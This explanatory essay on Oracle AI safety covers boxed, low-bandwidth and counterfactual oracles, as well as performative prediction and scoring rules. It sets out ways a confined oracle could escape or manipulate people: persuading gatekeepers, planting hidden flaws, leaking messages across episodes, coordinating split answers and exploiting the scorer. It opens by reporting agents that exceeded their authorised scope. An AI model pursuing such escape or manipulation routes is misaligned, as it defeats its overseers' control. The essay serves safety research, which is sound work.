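The wording of a norm can matter a lot. In another part of Choudhury and colleagues' study, agents did favours on 86 per cent of tasks by default. An instruction to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this to 61 per cent and left the harmful share almost unchanged, because owners saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them anyway. An instruction to edit only what their own task required reduced favours to zero. The owners still finished their own tasks, but the agents that needed help were stuck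 because the reviewer was absent. When the researchers kept the reviewer available throughout, favours also fell to zero, and 93 per cent of the requesting agents' tasks succeeded.

In 2026, laboratories reported that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces such behaviour partly to training. Developers reward a model for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI predicts they would approve of, but raters can be deceived or may not know what the model did. If a model learns a norm about side effects in this way, its training gives it much less reason to avoid side effects that raters miss than those they notice.

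## The confined oracle and the short list of allowed answers

The designers of an agent that can edit files and send messages have to anticipate many ways it could do harm. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines the alternative of physically confining an oracle. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs" but also "not particularly safe".

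### Safer than an agent, but not safe

A superintelligent AI with access to a factory could escape in countless ways, and a box removes most of them. Armstrong prefers crude barriers because an AI might hack an advanced lock using a blinking light, but it could not break down a wall without limbs.

People would also find it easier to agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each have to give an autonomous AI most of their own values to consider it safe, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong infers that a safe oracle needs a much shorter description than a safe agent and is therefore many orders of magnitude easier to specify, though he cautions against taking the estimate too literally.

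This argument covers only the oracle's own behaviour. The groups would still use accurate answers for very different purposes, and Armstrong acknowledges that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem that advice for defending against an attacker may also be enough to sabotage the attacker, so the designers still have to decide whom the oracle should help.

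A confined oracle is not particularly safe, because people read its answers. It could persuade even a well-meaning gatekeeper to release it by offering a world without poverty or disease, or it could supply a brilliant design with a hidden flaw. It could also gain power without deceiving anyone, by becoming so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

### Layers of precaution

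Armstrong divides the possible precautions into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances. Capability control restricts what the oracle can physically do and how much it can communicate. An oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would take much longer to persuade someone to release it than one that writes freely. Each of its answers carries at most about 1.6 bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An oracle that can give a probability to three digits has about 1,000 possible answers, or about 10 bits per answer. Developers can also reset the oracle after each run to disrupt long-term plans. Armstrong expects less from restricting what the oracle is told, because nobody can know how much it could infer from the questions.

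Motivational control means giving the oracle a motivation to stay in the box and tell the truth. Armstrong saw the most room for progress here but found faults in each method. Written rules need exact definitions of "the AI", "the box" and "staying in". Training by human feedback avoids the need for these definitions, but it teaches the oracle which responses win people's approval, and that is useful practice for manipulating them.

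Checks and balances are meant to catch an oracle that is already misbehaving. For example, people could ask only questions that they could eventually solve themselves, and then test a random sample of the answers. They must choose the sample after the oracle has replied, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. Suppose it gives 100,000 answers, and people test 1,000 and find them all correct. They can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the answers are false, but nearly 300 could still be false. Sampling therefore works well for measuring ordinary reliability, but it is poor at ruling out a single, carefully chosen deception.

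Armstrong found the exercise "generally discouraging", although he thought research could make progress with relatively little effort. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), which he co-wrote, describes the approach as only moderately promising and likely to work for a short period at best.

### A model in which release is always possible

The precautions above are hard to evaluate without knowing how persuasive an oracle could be. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) therefore assumes the worst case, in a model that Armstrong developed with O'Rorke in a later version of the paper. An oracle receives one question and chooses one of many possible outputs. At least one output, $e$, causes people to release the oracle, which earns it the maximum reward.

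An ordinary reward-maximising oracle chooses the output with the highest expected reward:

$$o^* = \arg\max_o \mathbb{E}[R(o)]$$

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the question is hard, so that the best honest answer has an expected reward of 0.8. Output $e$ has an expected reward of 1, so the oracle chooses it. An honest answer can tie with $e$ only if it is certain to earn a reward of 1. The oracle seeks release only as a means to reward, which it could secure outside the box, for example by taking over the machine that records it.

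Armstrong assumes the worst because nobody knows how capable such systems will become, how easily their answers could manipulate people, or how careful the users will be. If a design prevents release even when the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its designers don't have to estimate any of these. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for many real systems, so the test may reject designs that would be safe in practice. Armstrong also assumes, more optimistically, that the box has no technical flaws.

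The 2017 version restates the problem as a cryptography problem. Alice questions the oracle, while an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. The oracle earns the maximum reward if Eve learns a secret key. The key stands for the argument that would persuade Alice to open the box, and Eve stands for Alice after she has heard it. A longer argument has a better chance of persuading someone, so the oracle needs to transmit some minimum amount of information. This replaces a vague question about persuasion with a more precise one about how many bits the oracle can send.

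*Containment Verification* (2026) makes a similar worst-case assumption when verifying the software that surrounds an AI. The verifier assumes that the model could produce any output of the declared type, and checks that the software enforces its rules in every case. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the model's training or motives. But it covers only effects that pass through the software, so it doesn't cover a reader's decision to follow bad advice.

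### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle can answer only with an item from a list $L$, which Alice writes in advance. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so the number of items, $|L|$, must be far smaller than $2^k$. An answer chosen from a list of 26 company names, for instance, carries less than five bits.

The list tells the oracle what it can say, and the reward tells it what Alice wants to know. To find out which stock will do best over the next year, she can use

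$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $r(o)$ is the final rank of the chosen stock. The best stock earns 1 and the worst earns 0. If Alice cares more about finding the winner, she can use $1/r(o)$ instead. The two rewards can lead to different answers, as in this example with ten stocks.

| Stock | Final rank | Expected reward with $R(o)$ | Expected reward with $1/r(o)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
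| Steady | Always second | **0.89** | 0.50 |
| Risky | First or tenth, equally likely | 0.50 | **0.55** |

The reward can also depend on Alice's own opinion at the end of the year, so the oracle has to predict her verdict. Armstrong suggests giving the oracle a list of a thousand research projects. Alice funds the project it picks and another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle if she judges that its choice did better.

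He later held a contest for useful questions. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the joint winners for this kind of oracle were proposals to have it predict crime and criticise plans. In the second proposal, people list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks the most promising. The people then spend equal time on that one and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

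The reward must be episodic, so that nothing after one bounded period affects the oracle's reward. In the stock example, the episode lasts a year, after which Alice enters the rank and the oracle receives its reward. The oracle gains nothing from a later release, so it has no reason to send part of a dangerous message for another oracle to finish.

If the oracle also cares about later episodes, it might leak the message a few bits at a time. Armstrong's remedy is for Alice to ask questions with one clearly best answer, so that the oracle loses a lot of reward if it uses its answer as a signal. This works only if the oracle cares very little about later episodes. Suppose the best answer earns 0.95, the next best earns 0.60, and the oracle values all its possible future gains at 0.01. It would lose at least 0.35 by sending a signal, so it answers honestly. If the next best answer earned 0.945,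 it would lose only 0.005, and the signal would be worth sending.

### When the answer changes the outcome

The list limits how much the oracle can communicate, but people still read the answer and react to it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of an oracle that predicts a stock's price a week ahead. Traders who know the prediction will take it into account, which could make it wrong or make it come true.

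Armstrong therefore recommends questions whose best answer stays the same when people know it. He calls these "top-answer-preserving". If $\phi$ means that the oracle gives no answer, the condition is

$$\arg\max_{o \in L}\mathbb{E}(R(o) \mid \phi) = \arg\max_{o \in L}\mathbb{E}(R(o) \mid o)$$

The left side is the item that would score best if nobody heard an answer. The right side is the item that scores best when the oracle names it. Suppose a mining company would finish first if the oracle said nothing, and a toy company would finish fifth. If naming the toy company would start a rush to buy its shares and make it the likely winner, the condition fails, and the oracle would be choosing the winner instead of predicting it.

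Armstrong trained a small neural network on an artificial version of this problem with 26 companies, labelled A to Z. Expected profit fell by 1 from each company to the next, from 23 for A to −2 for Z. The network saw 14 companies at a time and had to name the most profitable. In one version, its answer had no effect. In the other, naming A, C, E and so on raised that company's profit by 10, while naming any of the others lowered it by 10.

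The network was more accurate when its answers had no effect, since it only had to pick the earliest letter on the list. When companies reacted, the best strategy was to pick the earliest letter that benefited from being named, except in rare cases. Suppose the list contains B, and the earliest letter that benefits is K. Without an announcement, B's expected profit would be 22 and K's would be 13. Naming B would reduce its profit to 12 and naming K would raise K's to 23, so the network should name K. This is harmless with imaginary companies, but it shows that a short list and an episodic reward don't stop an oracle from favouring predictions that its own answer helps to fulfil. A different design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this by basing its reward on cases where nobody reads the answer.

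### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A list short enough to be safe may be too short to be useful, so Alice might try to divide a long answer among several oracles. Suppose her question has 1,024 possible answers, numbered from 0 to 1,023. The correct answer is 205, but answer 618 would lead people to release the oracles. A single oracle choosing from the full list could send 10 bits, enough to name 618, but Alice considers only 5 bits safe.

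She therefore uses two oracles and limits each to 32 possible answers, or 5 bits. The first gives a number $a$ and the second a number $b$, both from 0 to 31, and Alice reads the full answer as $32a + b$. The correct answer, 205, requires $a = 6$ and $b = 13$, and the dangerous one, 618, requires $a = 19$ and $b = 10$. Neither oracle can output 618 alone, but together they can produce any of the $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ answers.

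Suppose each oracle has an expected reward of 0.9 for the correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for release. If the first oracle has said 19, the correct answer is no longer possible. The second can get 0 for almost any reply, or 1 for saying 10, so it says 10. The first oracle can foresee this, and it says 19 because the reward for release is higher than the 0.9 it expects for the correct answer.

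The oracles don't need to exchange messages. If they answer at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. With these rewards, an oracle does better by giving its half of 618 if it thinks the other is more than about 47 per cent likely to do the same. Two copies of the same system might well be that confident.

Armstrong illustrates the failure with a hundred doors, one hiding a prize and the rest hiding traps. One oracle gives the first digit of the door's number and another gives the second. Alice can't reward either until she has both digits and opens a door, so both oracles gain if their combined answer reveals the key to Eve.

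His solution is to change the problem so that Alice can check each part separately. Suppose there are ten doors, with another ten behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door confirms that it was correct. Alice asks about the first door, goes through it, and rewards the oracle. That episode ends before she asks about the next door. The first oracle gains nothing from helping the second to release anyone, so it answers honestly.

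This greatly limits which questions Alice can divide. Most large questions don't come with a sign after every step, and some steps take a long time to check. If each part of an investment plan takes a year to score, a plan with ten parts takes ten years.

Developers can also ask several oracles the *same* question and compare the replies. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes this as a check on lying, because a lie would succeed only if every oracle chose the same one. Armstrong's later example weakens this argument, since oracles that can complete a message together without communicating might also settle on the same lie. The earlier paper recommends using very different oracles that don't know one another's motives, which should make agreement harder.

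Using more oracles also means securing more boxes. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) relies on many superintelligent systems, each confined separately, and acknowledges that this raises the risk that at least one will escape. If each of ten boxes independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be almost 10 per cent.

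### Knowing which answers are safe

Alice has to keep the list well below the size of the shortest dangerous message, but she doesn't know that size. Armstrong notes that it could be very small if the box is badly built and open to hacking, or huge if the oracle had to persuade a large group of sceptical outsiders who each had a veto.

A short list gives Alice another way to check for danger. Before the oracle runs, she can consider what people would do if it chose each item. If all the resulting actions are acceptable, even a malicious choice can do only limited harm. With 32 ordinary stocks and a small sum to invest, the worst result is a bad investment.

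This check depends much more on what people will do with the answer than on how many bits it contains. A one-bit answer is dangerous if the question is "Should we connect you to the internet?" and people have agreed to follow the reply. Choosing from a list of 32 machine designs conveys only five bits, but any of the designs might be dangerous, and having another AI write the list would only move the problem to that AI.

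No general test is likely to sort all possible answers into safe and unsafe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves such a limit for programs. A short list is still possible, because Alice needs only some safe answers and can leave out any she doubts, but the result suggests that the list can't grow to include every harmless answer.

### What a few bits are worth

A few bits can be valuable when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 candidate drugs and needs a week to test each one. Testing them all would take almost 20 years. An oracle could name the best candidate in 10 bits, and the laboratory would lose only a week if the answer were wrong.

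But the test has to cover everything that matters. A drug might kill cancer cells in the laboratory and cause serious harm ten years later. If such a drug is on the list, a malicious oracle could choose it, and the week's test would seem to confirm the choice.

Mathematics often allows a more complete check. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) studies mathematical software partly for lessons about building safe oracles. A proof may be far too long for a low-bandwidth channel, but Armstrong's model allows automated tests before Alice sees anything. A program could check the proof inside the box and release only the word "valid". People would learn that the theorem is true without reading anything the oracle wrote. However, they would learn nothing else from the proof, and the checking program would need to have no errors that the oracle could exploit.

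Short answers are much less useful when people can't check them. The 2020 chess paper proposes games in which a player receives advice from an oracle that may be trying to mislead them. A typical position has a few dozen legal moves, so each recommendation carries only about five bits of information. But a player who can't see why a move is bad could still follow the advice into a lost position.

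### Thousands of questions

An oracle that gives 5 bits per answer will send 5,000 bits over 1,000 questions, enough for about 600 characters of ordinary text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that each answer gives the oracle another chance to pass on part of a secret message. Episodic reward is supposed to remove the motive for doing this, since an oracle that sends an early part is never rewarded for the whole message.

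But an honest answer could match part of a dangerous message by chance. In the example with 1,024 answers, the first oracle might output 19 because 19 is correct. The second could then output 10 and get the reward for release, even though Alice checked and rewarded the first answer separately. If honest answers are spread evenly over 32 possibilities and people remember the earlier ones, the second oracle gets such an opportunity about once in 32 questions.

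A longer key makes this much less likely. If the dangerous message takes three consecutive answers, the first two must both match by chance, which happens about once in 1,000 questions. If it takes ten answers, the first nine must match, which happens about once in 35 trillion. The low-bandwidth oracle can be used safely for thousands of questions if the shortest dangerous message is many times longer than a single answer, but Alice cannot reliably find out whether it is.

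A long series of answers can also change the world even if none of them contains a secret message. If a government asks an oracle every week which research project to fund, each answer may be correct by the government's standard, and each episode may be properly closed. After twenty years the oracle will have chosen about a thousand projects, and the government may no longer know how to choose them without it.

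## The oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong's low-bandwidth network favoured companies that gained from being named, because its reward depended on what happened after people read its answer. He and O'Rorke also describe a *counterfactual oracle*, which is rewarded only in the rare cases where nobody reads the answer. This oracle can reply with a number, a probability or a page of text rather than choosing from a short list, provided a machine can later score the reply without showing it to anyone.

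### From the question to the score

Suppose Alice wants to know how much profit a company will make next year. The procedure has four steps.

1. The oracle produces an answer, $o$, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random device outside the oracle's control decides whether an *erasure event*, $E$, takes place. Its probability might be one in a hundred.
3. If $E$ takes place, the answer stays hidden for good. A year later the company publishes its profit, $F$, and an automatic scorer compares the two numbers and gives the oracle a reward of $S(F,o)$.
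4. If $E$ doesn't take place, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then does Alice read the answer.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure event takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The shutdown comes before the reading so that the episode is over by the time the answer can influence anyone. Nothing Alice does in response can change the reward.

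### Deriving the best answer

The function $S$ has to be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster earns the highest expected score by reporting its true expectation. A simple example is the negative squared error, $S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$. With this rule the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E] = -P(E)\left[\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\big)^2\right]$$

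The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E)$, measures how uncertain the profit is when nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change it, because an unread answer has no effect on the company. It can only reduce the second term, which is zero when $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$. The best answer is therefore the expected profit if nobody reads the answer.

If the company would earn either 8 or 12 in that case, with equal probability, the expected profit is 10. The average squared error is 4 for an answer of 10 and 8 for an answer of 12. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the expected rewards are −0.04 and −0.08. Making erasures rarer shrinks both numbers by the same factor, so 10 stays the best answer.

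In the worst-case model of release, some message would persuade Alice to open the box. If the oracle sends that message, she reads it in 99 cases out of 100, but the reward is then fixed at 0. In the other case nobody reads it, and the scorer scores it as a bad forecast. Sending the message therefore lowers the expected reward, however persuasive it is. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument in a diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on the copy in which nobody read the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

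The derivation assumes that the answer can't affect whether $E$ takes place. This is important because squared error gives the oracle a negative reward after an erasure and 0 otherwise, so it would do best if erasures never happened. The oracle must also be unable to predict the random device. If it knew that Alice was going to read a particular answer, every possible answer would earn 0, and it would have no reason to prefer a true one.

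The reward also gives the oracle no reason to avoid a harmful answer. It removes the incentive to choose words for their effect on readers, but an honest forecast might still contain something dangerous, and no step in the procedure checks for that.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company earned its ordinary profit, $v$. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70 per cent of $v$ plus 60 per cent of the prediction:

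$$F = 0.7v + 0.6o$$

For a company with an unread value of 10, the source of the reward makes a large difference.

| Cases that earn reward | Best answer | Profit after people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased answers | 10 | 13 |
| Public answers | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The counterfactual oracle answers 10, and the company then earns $7 + 6 = 13$. An oracle rewarded for being right when people read its answer looks for a number that is still correct after they react to it. It solves $o = 7 + 0.6o$ and answers 17.5. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that comes true because people act on it.

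Both answers change the company's profit, because investors react to either one. But the oracle's reward for answering 10 doesn't depend on their reaction, whereas 17.5 is correct only because of it.

A network can drift into self-fulfilling predictions without any plan to influence people. Suppose its developers retrain it every year on the latest published profit. It predicts 10 and the company earns 13, so it next predicts 13 and the company earns 14.8. The next profit is 15.88, and each year the prediction moves 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 17.5. A network that learns only from erased years would keep predicting 10.

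### Learning from a few hidden cases

An oracle that already understands the world could work out the best answer from the reward formula, but a neural network has to learn from scored examples. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in machine-learning terms. The network answers every question, a random draw picks some of the questions for training, and people use the answers to the others.

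Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a similar method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. His version labels a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has acted. Any case might become a training case, so the system can't behave well only on the training cases.

The network gets few examples to learn from unless Alice gives up many answers. If she asks 1,000 questions and erases 1 per cent of the answers, the network gets about ten scored examples. Erasing 20 per cent would provide about 200, but Alice would lose a fifth of the answers she wanted. Each example may also take a year to score.

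Training might also produce a network whose goal differs from the one in the formula. If the network learns to reduce its errors in future training cases as well as the present one, it again has an incentive to influence people through the answers they read. It might encourage them to ask easier questions or use its answers to make the world more predictable. The reward formula is episodic, but that helps only if the network has learned to optimize for one episode at a time.

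### Predictions that change their subject

The problem of self-fulfilling predictions predates AI. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces a debate that began in the 1920s about whether anyone can predict social events, given that people react to predictions. In 1954 Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that a correct public prediction exists under certain conditions. For the probability of a single event, the argument assumes that the public's reaction changes continuously with the forecast. At least one forecast between 0 and 1, called a *fixed point*, must then equal the probability that it brings about.

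Without continuity there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which any forecast that could be published is wrong. If the forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50 per cent, officials impose social distancing and there are few infections. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent or lower, they do nothing and there are many infections.

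Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the subject into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that considers a customer likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. They measure a model by its average loss on the data that result from using it:

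$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data once people act on the model's predictions, $Z$ is a case drawn from it, and $\ell$ is the loss. A *performatively optimal* model minimizes this average. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged.

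These two models can differ even in a simple case adapted from their example of a biased coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus one-fifth of the amount by which the public forecast exceeds 50 per cent.

| Public forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

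The forecast of 75 per cent is exactly right, but a forecast of 83.3 per cent scores better even though it overstates the chance of heads. The higher forecast makes heads more likely, and forecasts of a more predictable coin tend to score better. This gain is larger than the penalty for the error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the 26 companies, with squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, so the yearly predictions settle, in this case at 17.5. If each extra unit of predicted profit raised the real profit by more than one unit, the predictions would move further from a stable value every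 year. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react only weakly.

Later work extended these results to models that learn partly from their own output. According to a review also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining still converges if generated data make up a small enough part of the training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar stability for language models. But convergence may not be reassuring for an oracle, because the model may converge to a self-fulfilling prediction.

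### When a proper scoring rule rewards a wrong forecast

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues ask whether a better scoring rule could make an expert report a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches what the expert believes will happen once the forecast is public. They use this match as their standard of honesty.

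For every strictly proper scoring rule, the public could react to forecasts in a way that makes some other forecast score higher than a fixed point, even when there is only one fixed point. If the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably varied range, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

The company experiment avoids this problem because the prediction changes the average profit but not the uncertainty around it. A forecast of a probability usually changes both, since an event with a 95 per cent chance is less uncertain than one with a 60 per cent chance.

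Their example of a bank run shows how much this could matter. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability $p$ that customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers' reactions make the actual probability

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points. Honest forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both have an average squared error of 0.09. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the actual probability becomes 94.6 per cent and the average error falls to 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI trained only to make accurate public forecasts would therefore do best by causing the run.

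They find scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as anyone likes, provided there are only two possible outcomes and the strength of the public's reaction has a known limit. These rules are impractical because accuracy must matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

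In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The reactions were linear and the worlds were tiny, so this is only a rough guide to the errors to expect in practice.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a system might come to exploit any of this even if its training never calculates the effect of a prediction on the world. The system might search internally for answers with a high expected score, or developers might keep the models that score best after release. A model trained only on historical data might also start to use its influence once it has some. Developers might also build powerful models by a method that doesn't rely on small step-by-step corrections.

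Other training methods do lead to fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend holding the outcome probabilities constant while adjusting the forecast, then repeating with the new probabilities. The system then has no preference for one fixed point over another, but the starting forecast still determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, a forecast that starts just below 60 per cent drifts down to 10, and one that starts just above drifts up to 90. The AI wouldn't be aiming at either result, but the bank's customers could still be harmed.

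Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a simpler model that strictly proper scoring rules can fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a class of rules that avoids the problem in that model. The counterfactual oracle instead keeps an ordinary proper scoring rule but is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so people's reactions to the answer can't affect its score.

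### A forecast for a world that never heard it

Alice has to remember that the answer describes a world in which she didn't read it. If she takes 10 as a forecast of the company's actual earnings, she will be wrong by 3.

This helps when she wants a warning. If she asks how many people an epidemic will infect, she wants to know what will happen unless someone acts, and she hopes that her response will make the answer false. An oracle rewarded when its published answers prove accurate could favor warnings that people ignore.

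Heitzig objects that in other cases the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". Alice knows when she asks that she will read the answer, so the premise that she never learns it is false. A founder who asks about her company's prospects wants to know what will happen after investors have also seen the forecast. Heitzig is right about what the founder needs, but the counterfactual answer is still correct for a different question. Someone who knows how investors react could also work out the 13 from the 10, but few people will know that.

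Heitzig also wouldn't let the oracle choose among self-fulfilling answers. If forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both come true, the oracle would be deciding about the founder's future by picking one. The proposed oracle instead reports a range set by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the value without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. For the company above, the range would be 10 to 17.5. This shows Alice how much the forecast might matter, but a very wide range won't be much help in her decision. Proper scoring rules are also poorly suited to eliciting ranges, so developers couldn't simply train for such answers with the reward $I_E \cdot S(F,o)$.

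Another option is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the pandemic example, the oracle could predict few infections if officials impose distancing and many if they don't. Boeken and colleagues show that this restores a correct forecast if the listed responses cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. The method would fail if the forecast also led people to stay at home on their own, unless the list included that response.

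But separate forecasts create a new incentive, because the oracle may influence which response people choose. Hudson repeats an example in which one plan has a 50 per cent chance of success and another has a 25 per cent chance. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result of whichever plan people choose. If it is honest, they choose the better plan and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better plan has only a 20 per cent chance, they choose the worse one, and its expected score rises to −0.56 because that plan's failure is fairly predictable.

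Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering people towards a predictable plan, because that makes every predictor's forecasts more accurate. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the choice of plan, and the method also removed manipulation that earlier training had produced. The basic proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which real systems won't.

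The counterfactual approach has remained influential despite these alternatives. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. One of the proposed safeguards is to ask it about a world that its answer doesn't affect.

### Questions that a machine can score

A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that can still be scored after an erasure. It can forecast the company's profit, because the company will publish the figure whether or not anyone reads the forecast. The question "Which research team should we fund?" doesn't work as worded, because if nobody reads the answer, nobody funds the team and the scorer has nothing to measure.

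Armstrong suggests a way round this in *Contest*, the announcement of his competition for useful questions. Alice commits to funding two randomly chosen research teams for a year whenever an erasure occurs, and then comparing their performance. She can then ask the oracle which team is likely to outperform the others most consistently. But with 1,000 candidate teams, a random pair includes any particular team only once in 500 erasures on average. An oracle that already has a good model of research teams might work with so little feedback, but one that has to learn from it would learn very slowly.

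The best suggestions for this kind of oracle in the competition used it to speed up difficult human work. Alice might ask for the report that a group of experts would produce in a year. After an erasure, the experts spend the year writing it, and a program compares their text with the oracle's. Otherwise, she gets the predicted report immediately. The method can save a lot of labour, but the experts must be ready to do the work after any erasure. The reports would also be limited to what the experts could have written themselves.

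### The scorer and the second oracle

The automatic scorer still processes answers that are erased before anyone reads them. If an answer could exploit a fault in the scorer's software and make it record a perfect score, the oracle would have a reason to give that answer instead of an honest one. In the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant explains that the design therefore depends on a secure automated system. People and other systems that are open to manipulation must not see the answers that determine the reward. A narrow answer format would help, since a scorer that accepts only a number between 0 and 1,000 is much easier to secure than one that processes a page of text, but it would give up part of the design's advantage over a short list.

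The scorer must also receive accurate figures. If someone inside the company can falsify its published profit, the oracle will learn to predict the falsified number.

The design also requires that people not put the same question to another oracle after an erasure. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a counterfactual oracle with its own random device. When the device erases the answer from Alice's oracle, investors read the answer from Bob's, so the company's profit is not the 10 it would be if nobody read a prediction. If Bob's oracle answers 10, the profit is 13, and Alice's oracle learns to answer 13. When Bob's answer is erased, investors read 13 from Alice's oracle, so Bob's learns to answer 14.8. The answers keep rising this way until both reach 17.5. Each oracle learns only when its own answer is unread, but together they still produce the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was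 meant to prevent.

Using one random device to erase both answers at once would solve this problem. But every group with an oracle would have to agree to use that device, including competitors who might prefer to keep their oracle secret.

### Erasures that happen only in the planning model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version that separates learning from planning and never has to withhold a real answer. The system first learns from experience how its surroundings, including the people in them, react to what appears on its screen. It then uses this knowledge to construct an imaginary *planning world*, in which people ask the same question but always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the text that best predicts what happens in that world and displays it on the real screen.

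In the company example, the oracle calculates that the company will earn 10 if the screen stays blank, so it displays 10. As before, it gains nothing by manipulating readers, because nobody in the planning world sees its answer.

Alice now gets an answer every time, and she doesn't have to fund random teams or wait a year to score a hidden forecast. The system scores each possible answer inside its own model, so there is no outside scorer whose records it could gain by altering. However, this design requires a separate model that the developers can edit. The original design needs only a reward, so it can in principle work with a network whose internal workings nobody understands.

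The main difficulty is learning what would happen with a blank screen, because the real screen is never blank. Suppose the oracle has always displayed each company's unread value, and the companies have always earned 1.3 times that amount. These records fit the true rule, in which the prediction raises the profit, but they fit equally well if predictions have no effect. A system that drew the second conclusion would expect a profit of 13 with a blank screen, and would display 13 instead of 10. It could discover its mistake by comparing the resulting profit of 14.8 with the earlier records, but if it learned only from the latest results, it would drift towards 17.5 again.

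Holtman treats Armstrong and O'Rorke's real erasures as one way to solve this problem, because they provide examples of what happens when people get no answer. Old cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question could also serve as examples. Someone who has read a forecast of next month's rainfall knows no more about the company's profit than someone looking at a blank screen. Using these cases could reduce the need for real erasures, provided the system can tell which questions are unrelated.

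The second-oracle problem remains in a different form. If people usually consult another oracle when the first one gives them nothing, an accurate model will show them doing so in the planning world. The first oracle's answer would then describe a world where people had heard the other oracle's forecast, and Alice would find the answer harder to interpret.

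## The question-answerer sealed in a room with its operator

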